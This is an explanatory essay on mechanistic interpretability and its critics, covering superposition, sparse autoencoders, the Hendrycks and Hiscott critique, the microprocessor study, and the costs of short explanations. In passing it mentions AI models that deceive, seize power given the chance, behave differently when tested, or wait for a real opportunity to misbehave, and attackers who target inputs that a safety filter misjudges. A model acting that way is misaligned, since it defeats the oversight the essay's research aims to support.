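# Criticisms of Mechanistic Interpretability as a Research Program

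## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what do its critics say?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying what its internal parts compute and how they interact. A neural network is a program that runs on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the program does its task well, so no engineer writes down the method the finished network uses. Researchers in this field try to recover that method from the network itself. Critics say the effort has produced little for the money and talent put into it, and some doubt that networks use any method a person could follow.

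### From text to activations

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, predicts the next piece of a text. Given the words "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", it splits them into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each token with a list of thousands of numbers. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) compares such a list to a longitude and latitude. The list gives a word's position in a space with thousands of dimensions. In that space, "cat" is near "dog", and Paris minus France plus Italy gives Rome.

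The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between positions in the text, so the list at the last word, "of", can pick up information about the bridge. A set of neurons then processes each position separately. A neuron is a computing unit that outputs a single number, called its activation, for each input. Researchers say the neuron fires when this number is large. They also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers at some point in the network. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "California" should score highest.

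What a neuron does to the list is simple enough to write down. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it as adding the neuron's activation times one fixed vector to a running total that the layers pass along. If x is that running total at one position, a layer's neurons change it to

x + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each a is a neuron's activation, which depends on the text, and each w is its fixed vector, which does not. A neuron whose vector raises the score of "California" will push towards "California" whenever its activation is positive, whatever made it fire.

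### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a concept or property that a network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. One direction might stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the activations at the word "Bridge" would then point strongly in that direction. A circuit is a small set of connected parts that, according to the researchers, carries out a particular task. Here, it might consist of neurons that fire on the bridge's name, the attention that carries the result forward to "of", and further neurons that raise the score of "California".

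Explaining the network would be much easier if every neuron stood for one feature, but early researchers kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The neuron that fires on the bridge, for example, might also fire on Korean text. Their leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. The 2023 explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that hold five concepts. The two activations are the axes of a flat graph, and the five concepts point outwards from the centre, 72 degrees apart. Any one concept alone is easy to read off. But if two concepts that sit two places apart occur together, their sum points at the concept between them, at about 62% of full strength, and later layers may wrongly treat that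 concept as present. A network can tolerate such errors as long as each feature is rarely active, a condition that *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* also gives.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, distinguishes superposition from neuron polysemanticity in a glossary that *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes. People often treat the two as the same thing. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, two neurons might represent only two features, each lying diagonally between the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, yet rotating the axes separates the features perfectly. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a network represents more features than it has neurons.

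The sparse autoencoder (SAE) was the field's main answer to superposition. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − Df‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

where x is the original activation, the columns of D are the learned feature directions, and f records how strongly each feature is present. The left-hand term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The right-hand term penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance. The thousands of numbers at the word "Bridge" might come out as a few dozen features, to which a person could attach names such as "San Francisco" or "landmarks". Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild stays unexplained.

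A name for a neuron or a feature is a guess until someone tests it. One test is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network to see what changes. For example, researchers can set the bridge neurons to zero and check whether "California" is still the top prediction. They can also keep the proposed circuit intact and ablate everything else. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the result matches the full network's behavior. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, such as whether a sentence concerns California. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

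Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Anthropic demonstrated this publicly in May 2024. Its researchers had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and they added it to the model's internal representation of every word. Lee recounts that the chatbot then mentioned the bridge in its answers, whatever the question.

### From image neurons to language models, and back to neurons

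The original project was a series of articles on circuits that Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Most of the articles were about InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They found neurons with a clear role, such as detecting curves, but also one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons like that one blocked further neuron-by-neuron analysis, according to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). Olah's group at Anthropic then turned to language models and launched the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research aimed at reverse engineering them "into human-understandable computer programs".

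Two results from 2023 seemed to rule out the neuron as a unit of study. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes both. In a small one-layer language model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and within a year Anthropic had extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) applied circuit tracing to a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces a graph for a single prompt, in which the nodes are features and the links show how much one feature contributed to another. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations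 including Google DeepMind, replicated and extended the work.

In 2026 several teams returned to neurons as the unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAE features do, and introduced a circuit-tracing method based on neurons. In an October essay, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its founding evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. A technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November.

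Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the running total as well as what makes them fire. One neuron adds "John" both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on a prompt about the fourth Gospel (John the evangelist). It looks polysemantic if one considers only what makes it fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

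IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that Nanda was unpersuaded by Cammarata's essay. He called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and said its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose. The best-known criticisms of the field all predate this ongoing argument and come from years when most people on both sides took superposition for granted.

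### What the founders hoped for

The most ambitious aim of mechanistic interpretability was to explain a model fully and so provide some assurance that it is safe. Nanda used the phrase "enumerative safety" for the idea that researchers might list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous capabilities or intentions. Nanda also listed twenty ways interpretability might reduce risk, several of them far more modest. One was to audit a model for deception by examining parts of it, as a fallback if the science proved harder than hoped.

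Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 of achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He also saw uses beyond safety, in explaining decisions where the law requires an explanation and in understanding patterns in DNA and protein data that models can predict but scientists cannot yet interpret. In *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), the imagined benefit is that engineers would turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deceiving, and watch its internals while it runs. The essay also reports Olah's concern that much of what goes on in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

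### Two critiques from 2023

Stephen Casper's *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve posts, judged the field by its practical usefulness to engineers. It argued that papers relied on examples chosen for being clear or striking, and on toy tasks with solutions so simple that the right explanation was easy to guess. Human experts came up with these explanations through long manual effort, and nobody had shown how to do the same for a large model on a hard problem. It also said the field had not given engineers a tool that could compete with the ones they already used.

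Casper also warned that finding a circuit, a subnetwork that performs a task, may amount to little more than compression, since one can "train" a network on a task just by deleting the weights that do not help. In Casper's view, a useful explanation should let someone predict the network's response to new inputs, control the network by editing it, or replace part of it with a simpler program. Casper thought some studies, including the one on curve detectors, left little room for doubt, and wanted exploratory work to continue as a smaller share of the field's research.

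Casper questioned whether the results were good enough, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) questioned how even good results would be used. If a researcher finds a feature for guns, the model may be dangerous or may simply be able to recognise a gun. The properties that worry people, such as skill at hacking, are high-level abilities made of many harmless pieces. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reported a similar point from Nanda, that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. This is a serious objection to merely listing features. It is a weaker objection to studying circuits, which are supposed to describe how features combine, although Segerie regarded checking circuits as the same doomed plan in new terms.

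Segerie borrowed a point about deception from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A model that would seize power if it got the chance need not contain any plan to do so beforehand, so an inspector could look in the right place and find nothing. Segerie also expected easier methods to detect deception first, and thought that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a model deceiving people, ordinary prompting would probably have contributed more than interpretability.

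Segerie also objected that interpretability was taking up too many researchers. At one AI safety training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. Segerie argued that the work might even do harm, by giving developers a false sense of control or helping them build more capable systems. Segerie admitted to erring on the side of overstatement to start an argument, and still wanted some researchers to stay in the field.

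### The Hendrycks and Hiscott argument

The fullest single statement of the case came in May 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, wrote for a general readership in the online magazine AI Frontiers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

1. Complex systems resist reduction. A large AI model, like the weather or a brain, has huge numbers of parts joined by weak connections, and scientists understand such systems through their high-level patterns.
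2. Short explanations lose edge cases, the rare or unusual inputs on which the common rule gives the wrong prediction. People can only work with a short explanation, and edge cases are often where the risks arise.
3. Past results did not last. Since 2015 one method after another has caused excitement and then disappointed under closer study.
4. A top-down approach, which starts from a behaviour or high-level concept and finds the overall pattern of activity that goes with it, works better than a bottom-up approach, which first identifies the smallest working parts.

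Therefore, labs and funders should spend less on mechanistic interpretability and plan as if it will not succeed.

The claims about complexity and short explanations are claims of principle, so if true, they apply to any future tool. In the bridge example, a circuit for "California" might not explain how the model handles a prompt about a replica of the bridge in another state, and on this view a better SAE would only leave other cases unexplained. The claim that past results did not last is empirical, so new experiments can strengthen or overturn it. The preference for top-down work draws on both principle and evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott support it by analogy with meteorology and psychology, and with the results so far of representation engineering, a top-down method that Hendrycks helped develop.

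Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. The record could be as poor as Hendrycks and Hiscott say for reasons unrelated to complexity. The subtitle of their article attributes the failure to "a flawed foundational assumption", but bad tools would produce the same record, and Cammarata blames bad tools for much of the apparent mess. Researchers might also produce solid, repeatable findings about particular circuits but never a complete account of a large model. Enumerative safety would then be impossible, but a monitor for one specific kind of misbehaviour might still be worth building.

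Hendrycks and Hiscott present their conceptual points first but put more weight on the field's record. They say the conceptual points offer "some intuition", then turn to what they call data and conclude that returns have been "roughly nonexistent". A few durable successes would be enough to refute that strong claim, though not enough to show that the money was well spent. The wording also differs between versions of the article. The newsletter edition opens by reporting that Google DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, while the version on the AI Frontiers website says it was deprioritising sparse autoencoders, which are one method within the field.

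Even if mechanistic interpretability has had poor returns, moving its funding elsewhere is justified only if top-down methods, or some other kind of safety research, would achieve more with the same money. Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field's funding to be based on its track record, though they do not ask for the work to stop. They think the funding has so far been based on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers.

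## Can a complex system be explained from its parts?

Hendrycks and Hiscott's first conceptual point in AI Frontiers is that complex systems resist reduction to simple mechanisms. If that means a large neural network cannot be explained from its parts, better tools will not make mechanistic interpretability succeed. Evidence from other sciences supports the narrower claim that knowing a system's parts is rarely enough to predict its behavior. Scientists have still often explained systems by taking them apart.

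### Weather, minds and parking spaces

Hendrycks and Hiscott support the point with examples from other sciences. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule in the air. Biologists do not start from subatomic particles, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by measuring what each neuron contributed. Large AI models are complex too, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think this is because more complex networks have turned out to be more powerful.

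In these comparisons, scientists still use parts, but they choose parts of a convenient size. A computer weather forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the laws of physics to the air in each one. Interpretability researchers do not start from the smallest parts either. They do not trace electrons through a chatbot's hardware, and most recent work concerns neurons, features and circuits rather than single weights. The weather analogy does not show whether a feature is more like a molecule or a box of air.

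The psychological comparison draws on Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who observed that "we know more than we can tell". Drivers, for example, often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the one next to it. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that if people cannot spell out their own reasoning, it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model's. But Polanyi's paradox is about what people can report of themselves. Interpretability researchers can measure a model's activations, so they do not depend on its reports. A driver's inability to explain the choice would matter much less to an observer who could record every neuron in the driver's brain, replay the moment and change one neuron at a time. That observer might still end up with a lot of data and no explanation, but that is a different problem from Polanyi's.

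Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice, from *The Quark and the Jaguar*, to work at the level with the "most invariances", meaning the level where regularities are most stable. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open which level that is. Horgan writes in *Murray Gell-Mann and “The End of Science”* that the book puts theories that apply everywhere at the top of science, including the second law of thermodynamics and Gell-Mann's own quark model. These two theories cover very different levels, from the behaviour of vast collections of particles to what protons are made of. Researchers have to find the most regular level of a neural network by experiment, and it could be a low one.

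### What "emergent" does and does not imply

Hendrycks and Hiscott call a property emergent if it appears once a system is complex enough but is absent from a smaller number of the same components. The best-known defence of this idea is *More Is Different* (1972), in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued against the view that only particle physicists study anything fundamental. Anderson fully accepted reductionism, the claim that everything obeys the same basic laws, but rejected the claim that someone who knew those laws could start from them and rebuild the universe. He called this second claim, which people often confuse with the first, the constructionist hypothesis.

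One of the essay's examples is a series of molecules. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms and slips through it to the other side about 30 billion times a second, turning the molecule inside out. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it flipping at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip, so a left-handed one stays left-handed. The same quantum laws govern all four, yet somewhere along the series handedness becomes a lasting property that chemists must account for. Such properties are hard to predict from the basic laws. Physicists had every basic law they needed to explain superconductivity, in which a material conducts electricity without resistance, 30 years before anyone explained it.

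Emergence in this sense means that one cannot derive the behaviour of the whole from the laws of its parts without new concepts. The behaviour can still depend on the parts, and taking the whole apart can still be useful. Anderson expected synthesis, which works from parts to whole, to be "all but impossible", but thought analysis, which works from whole to parts, could be "fruitful in all kinds of ways". His evidence for the value of analysis included the reduction of genetics to biochemistry.

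Most mechanistic interpretability is analysis, in which researchers start with a trained network's behavior and look for the parts responsible. Enumerative safety, the hope of listing every feature and checking the list for dangerous ones, also requires synthesis, because researchers must predict what the features would do together in untested situations. Anderson's argument challenges enumerative safety but mostly does not apply to the search for particular circuits.

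### A radio, a chip and a worm

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) illustrated the problem with a comic scenario in which biologists try to repair a broken transistor radio using the methods of their field. They would obtain many identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. A lucky researcher would find a wire whose removal stops the music. Rival laboratories would argue over whether a long metal object or a graphite one was the important component, until someone discovered a switch that selects between them.

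These methods would work if the fault were a single burnt-out part, but they would probably fail if several adjustable parts were slightly out of tune, because neither the parts' appearance nor the wiring would reveal the fault. Yet a trained repairman could fix the radio, which had only about a hundred components. Lazebnik concluded that biologists lacked a precise, quantitative language like the engineer's circuit diagram, and dismissed the excuse that cells are too complex for one. The essay criticizes how biologists studied parts, but not explanation from parts, which is how the repairman succeeds.

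A neural network consists almost entirely of adjustable parts. Neurons in the same layer do the same kind of arithmetic and differ only in their weights, so the warning about removal experiments applies fairly strongly to them. But researchers can read every weight from a file, whereas biologists struggle to measure the equivalent settings in a cell.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so they could check the results against the truth. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, connect to one another. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip exactly. They ran the opening seconds of three video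 games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) on the simulation and treated each game as a "behaviour".

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and none is specific to a game |
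| Comparing activity with screen brightness | A few transistors with strong responses to brightness | The examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Measuring correlations between pairs | Very weak links, as if transistors acted independently | Large groups act together |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
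| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences between regions | The method also missed a real influence and reported a false one |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The removal experiment resembles ablation in interpretability research. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, two games needed a further 200, and 1,565 made no difference to any game. Someone who did not know how the chip worked would take the remaining 186, each needed by only one game, for "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors". An interpretability researcher who ablates a neuron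 while watching a single task could easily make the same mistake. The brightness result shows a similar risk in naming a neuron after whatever makes it fire.

The study also weakens a common reply to the critics, that complete access to a network makes it easy to explain. Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip, whose simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second, and still fell well short of a satisfying explanation of how it works.

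But the result does not favour a top-down approach. Some of the methods that failed were coarse, such as regional averages and patterns across the whole chip. Representation engineering, the top-down method that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, also looks for patterns across many units. A full explanation of the chip from its parts also exists, and computer science students learn it. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders belong to an arithmetic unit, which the processor uses to carry out instructions that it fetches from memory. Jonas and Kording blamed the methods for failing to find this hierarchy. They thought that anyone who knew to expect adders could have searched for them, and that the removal experiment would have meant far more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. Interpretability researchers already have this control, because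 they can write any prompt and run it again with one word changed.

How far the lesson applies to neural networks depends on whether they have a hierarchy comparable to the chip's. A small team designed the 6502 in tidy modules. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work gave scientists a reasonable account of the single neuron, but that scientists do not know what the brain's modules are or whether it has a similar hierarchy. Training does not guarantee that a neural network has one either.

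The nearest living case is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete map of its wiring, showing which cells can influence others. Single cells matter in so small an animal, and Jonas and Kording point out that destroying individual interneurons, the cells that link other neurons, can markedly change its behaviour. But a wiring map omits what each connection does, such as which chemical it uses and how strongly the receiving cell responds. Even with those details, Jonas and Kording saw no established way to work out function from a map. Existing methods did little more than sort cells into types.

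A researcher with a network's weights is better off than the worm biologists, because the weights specify what every connection does. But like Jonas and Kording, who could run a perfect copy of the chip, the researcher still has to work out how the system computes.

### Do networks survive the loss of whole layers?

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that models often keep much the same overall behaviour even when researchers remove entire layers. They call this a strong argument for the top-down approach, because it suggests that individual components reveal far less than the organisation between them. The argument depends on how many layers a model can lose, which ones, and on what tasks, but they do not specify any of these.

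If a language model can tolerate the loss of a layer, a known mechanism helps explain why. Each layer only adds to a running total, so removing one deletes some of the additions but leaves the earlier ones in place, whereas removing a step from an assembly line would stop production.

The chip example suggests that a part can be removable and still informative. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and found that nearly 45% made no difference to whether a game would start. Engineers can still say what those transistors are for, and they may matter for something other than starting a game. Checking whether a language model keeps "much the same overall behaviour" after a layer is removed is a similarly forgiving test. The layer could matter mainly on rare inputs, and Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves argue that many of the risks come from rare inputs.

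Redundancy makes ablation results hard to interpret. If two parts can do the same job, removing either one changes little, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither is involved. Neuroscientists face the same problem when one brain region takes over from a damaged one. The remedy is to remove parts in combination, but this quickly requires many tests, since a network with 100 candidate parts has 4,950 possible pairs. Redundancy is therefore a good reason to distrust conclusions from single ablations, but it gives no particular support to top-down methods, because researchers also study the organisation between components when they trace a circuit.

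### How biologists use mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott cite biology as a science of high-level patterns, but many of its advances came from finding mechanisms. Biochemists explained heredity in terms of the molecules that carry genes, and physiologists explained how neurons fire in terms of ion channels, pores in the cell membrane that open and close to control the flow of charged atoms.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that mechanisms nest inside one another. A scientist studying a brain circuit can treat "this neuron fires" as a simple step, while another can explain the firing in terms of ion channels. Both accounts are mechanistic and neither is more real than the other, so the choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to do. Williams and colleagues therefore reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that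 the field is reductionist. Their reply counters the idea that a mechanism must sit at the lowest level, but it is a weaker defence of researchers who hope to find the one correct way to divide up a network, a hope that Williams and colleagues also criticise.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook start from almost the same premise as the critics but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that once an AI system is complex enough, people should study it the way life scientists study organisms. Researchers would break a behaviour into sub-tasks, find the parts that perform each one, intervene on those parts, and try to put the system back together.

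Their main example is the curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues generated images that activated each neuron most strongly and grouped the neurons into families. They then traced the connections back to the input, through five layers and about 50,000 weights, and found simple edge filters feeding line detectors, which fed curve detectors. To check that the neurons were not just responding to particular curved objects, they tested them on artificial curves and varied the colour and fill. Finally, one of the team set the weights of a new curve-detecting network by hand, following the inferred design, and its responses closely matched the original's.

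That last step comes close to a test that Jonas and Kording describe, under which someone understands part of a system if they can replace it with a synthetic component. But the example involves a basic visual task in the early layers of one image network, and Kästner and Crook call it a proof of principle. They also concede that mechanistic research takes far more time and money than ordinary explanation methods, and might be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

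Kästner and Crook answer the objection that neuroscientists do not yet understand the brain by listing the advantages of studying neural networks. Researchers know a network's architecture, its training data (if the developer shares them) and every connection weight. They can run any experiment they can think of, exactly and repeatedly, and they can build networks that are easier to study. The chip experiment shows that these advantages are not enough to explain a system. But they make it much easier to discover that a proposed explanation is wrong than it is in biology, where testing a hypothesis can take a few dozen mice and several months.

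Biologists who took the chip study seriously still look for mechanisms. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene activity in single cells, likens its field to the neuroscience that Jonas and Kording criticised, because the field has plenty of data but few satisfying accounts of how genes regulate one another. The review proposes recording gene activity as it changes and combining the recordings with experiments that alter genes. It also acknowledges that modelling an entire regulatory network may not be feasible.

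### Must researchers run a network to know what it will do?

A more radical objection holds that no explanation, at any level, can replace running the system. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from late 2022, bases this on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its future state without working through all the steps in between. The solar system is reducible, because astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating every moment. Ecosystems are often irreducible, which is why ecologists struggle to predict what an invasive species will do. The post argues that an advanced AI system interacting with its surroundings will probably be irreducible too. If so, analysing its circuits cannot predict its behaviour more efficiently than running it in the same environment.

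The post cites the Human Brain Project, an attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons up, as a cautionary example. According to the post, the project cost $1.6 billion and almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it after a year. The post attributes the project's failure to irreducibility, but the evidence for this is thin. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan, quoted in the post, called the goal of a larger simulation "radically premature", which is a complaint about timing. Commenters on the post thought poor management and inflated goals could explain the failure just as well.

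A bigger weakness of the argument is that safety researchers rarely need the kind of prediction that irreducibility rules out. Nobody can say which moves the chess program AlphaZero will make without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will beat them. Similarly, a researcher might learn from a network's internals that it checks whether it is being tested and behaves differently if it is not. That would be worth knowing even if the model's exact words remained unpredictable. The post accepts that coarse models can make reliable predictions of limited scope, as the gas laws do without tracking molecules. It predicts that these will come from simple principles, such as those of game theory, and doubts that detailed study of circuits will produce them quickly enough. Irreducibility does not establish this forecast about the pace of research.

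One commenter objected that the argument proves too much, since people are also complicated, yet we predict one another quite well from goals and habits. Another pointed out that predictability comes in degrees. Chemists predict new cases well and ecologists badly, and nobody yet knows which group interpretability researchers will resemble. The ecologists whose work the post relies on add that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight even when they could not have forecast it. So irreducibility can prevent people from forecasting what a system will do without preventing them from explaining it afterwards. Running the system first to see what it does is also a poor option if it might do something harmful, or behave well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave.

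The argument is more persuasive when applied to a model's environment. A model's weights do not contain the websites it will visit or the other AI agents it will deal with. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, who defend mechanistic interpretability, concede that an explanation of a model may reveal little about a larger system in which it uses tools or works with many other models, just as a study of one bird may not explain how a flock moves.

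### Do networks contain explanations?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network contains something for researchers to find. They reason that a network can generalise to inputs outside its training data only by exploiting regularities in that data. A regularity allows a shorter description, as when one equation and a starting position replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. If a network has learned such regularities, its internal steps from input to output amount to an implicit explanation of its answer, which researchers can try to extract.

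This gives them a stricter standard than matching the network's outputs. Two pupils can both get 56 for 7 × 8, one from memory and the other by adding 7 eight times. An account of the first pupil's method would predict the second pupil's answer but be wrong about how that pupil reached it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require the activations sᵢ that an explanation implies at each layer i to be close to the network's actual activations xᵢ, for all inputs the explanation claims to cover. This test can show that a plausible explanation is wrong.

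The argument establishes less about whether people could understand what they extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a network may have memorised some answers, may rely on unreliable rules of thumb, or may use "alien concepts", which affect its behaviour but which no human could grasp. They call the contrary view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, given enough time and good tools, and its weak form that they can understand most of it.

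Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both forms as conjectures and offer no argument that either is true. They say that interpretability researchers should consider changing direction if someone disproves the weak form. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar point as a criticism, writing that it is only an assumption that models contain processes humans can grasp. The assumption held for the curve detectors, which perform a task that people already understood. It is less certain to hold for abilities that nobody knows how to program by hand.

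## Must a short explanation drop the rare cases?

Even if people can understand each process inside a network, there may be too many processes for anyone to take in. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that interpretability researchers have conflicting goals, because they want a description of a huge model that is highly detailed but short enough for a person to work with, ideally in short-term memory. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model.

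Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a paragraph could capture what a model does. If one did, they reason, the model could probably have been far smaller and cheaper to run. They expect a short explanation to lose the edge cases, because much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Hinton's point is a good reason to doubt that a pedestrian detector follows a few simple rules, but it might follow several thousand, each easy enough to understand, that no programmer would have thought of unaided.

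### What the last 0.1% costs

The argument is easier to assess as a trade-off between two numbers. One is the explanation's length in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The other is its error, the share of inputs on which it predicts the wrong output:

error = sum of p(x) over every input x for which E(x) ≠ M(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of input x, M(x) is the model's output, and E(x) is the output that the explanation predicts. According to the compression argument, any explanation of a large model that is short enough for a person to understand will have too large an error.

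Suppose a rule that takes 200 bits to state predicts the model correctly on 99.9% of inputs. The other 0.1% consists of 1,000 exceptions, each with a probability of one in a million. Each exception takes 30 bits to record, roughly 20 to identify it among a million possibilities and 10 to state what the model does. The complete description takes 200 + 1,000 × 30 = 30,200 bits, and more than 99% of that length covers 0.1% of the inputs. Dropping the exceptions cuts the description to 200 bits and lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But if the model answers a billion queries a day, the short explanation mispredicts roughly a million of those answers.

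An average score hides this. If researchers tested the 200-bit rule on 1,000 random inputs, they would have a 37% chance of finding no exceptions and giving it a perfect score. Even a test on 100,000 inputs would miss any particular exception about nine times in ten. The average also counts every error equally, so a wrong prediction about a soup recipe lowers the score as much as one about a nerve gas recipe.

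An adversary chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. After finding one exception, they can submit it as often as they like, and the explanation will be wrong every time. If engineers have built a safety filter on the 200-bit rule, the most useful inputs for an attacker are those the rule wrongly treats as harmless, all of which are among the dropped exceptions. The same problem can arise without an attacker if the rare input is a model's first real opportunity to misbehave.

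People may also tend to drop exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder's statement that explanation "may be detrimental in domains where exceptions are common". Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder studied this effect in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), where they asked 240 people to sort ten fictional vehicles into two types, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, so anyone who memorised the ten colours could sort them all correctly. There was also a pattern, in which one type suited cold climates and the other hot ones. For some participants the pattern always held, and for others two of the ten vehicles broke it.

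Some participants had to explain why each vehicle belonged to its type, while others said aloud whatever they were thinking. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never managed a perfect round in 15 attempts, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers learned the climate features better and the colours worse. A second experiment, with 164 people, was about which fictional individuals often gave to charity. Explaining again led to more errors when the patterns had exceptions, but made no significant difference when they did not.

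Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder designed their experiments so that explaining would do harm, using short lists of features and patterns that failed in two cases out of ten. They note that ignoring exceptions can help when data are noisy, and that trying to explain an anomaly sometimes leads to a discovery. Their participants also worked from memory and had only seconds to study each case, whereas an interpretability researcher can check a proposed rule against millions of inputs. The experiments are a fair warning that researchers may settle too early on a neat pattern, but they do not show that a good explanation has to leave out the exceptions.

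### Can a short explanation be exact?

The 1,000 exceptions in the example are expensive because they have nothing in common. When cases share a pattern, a short explanation can cover all of them. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates this with a small logic circuit. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. Its method, surprise accounting, measures length and error in the same unit:

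total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

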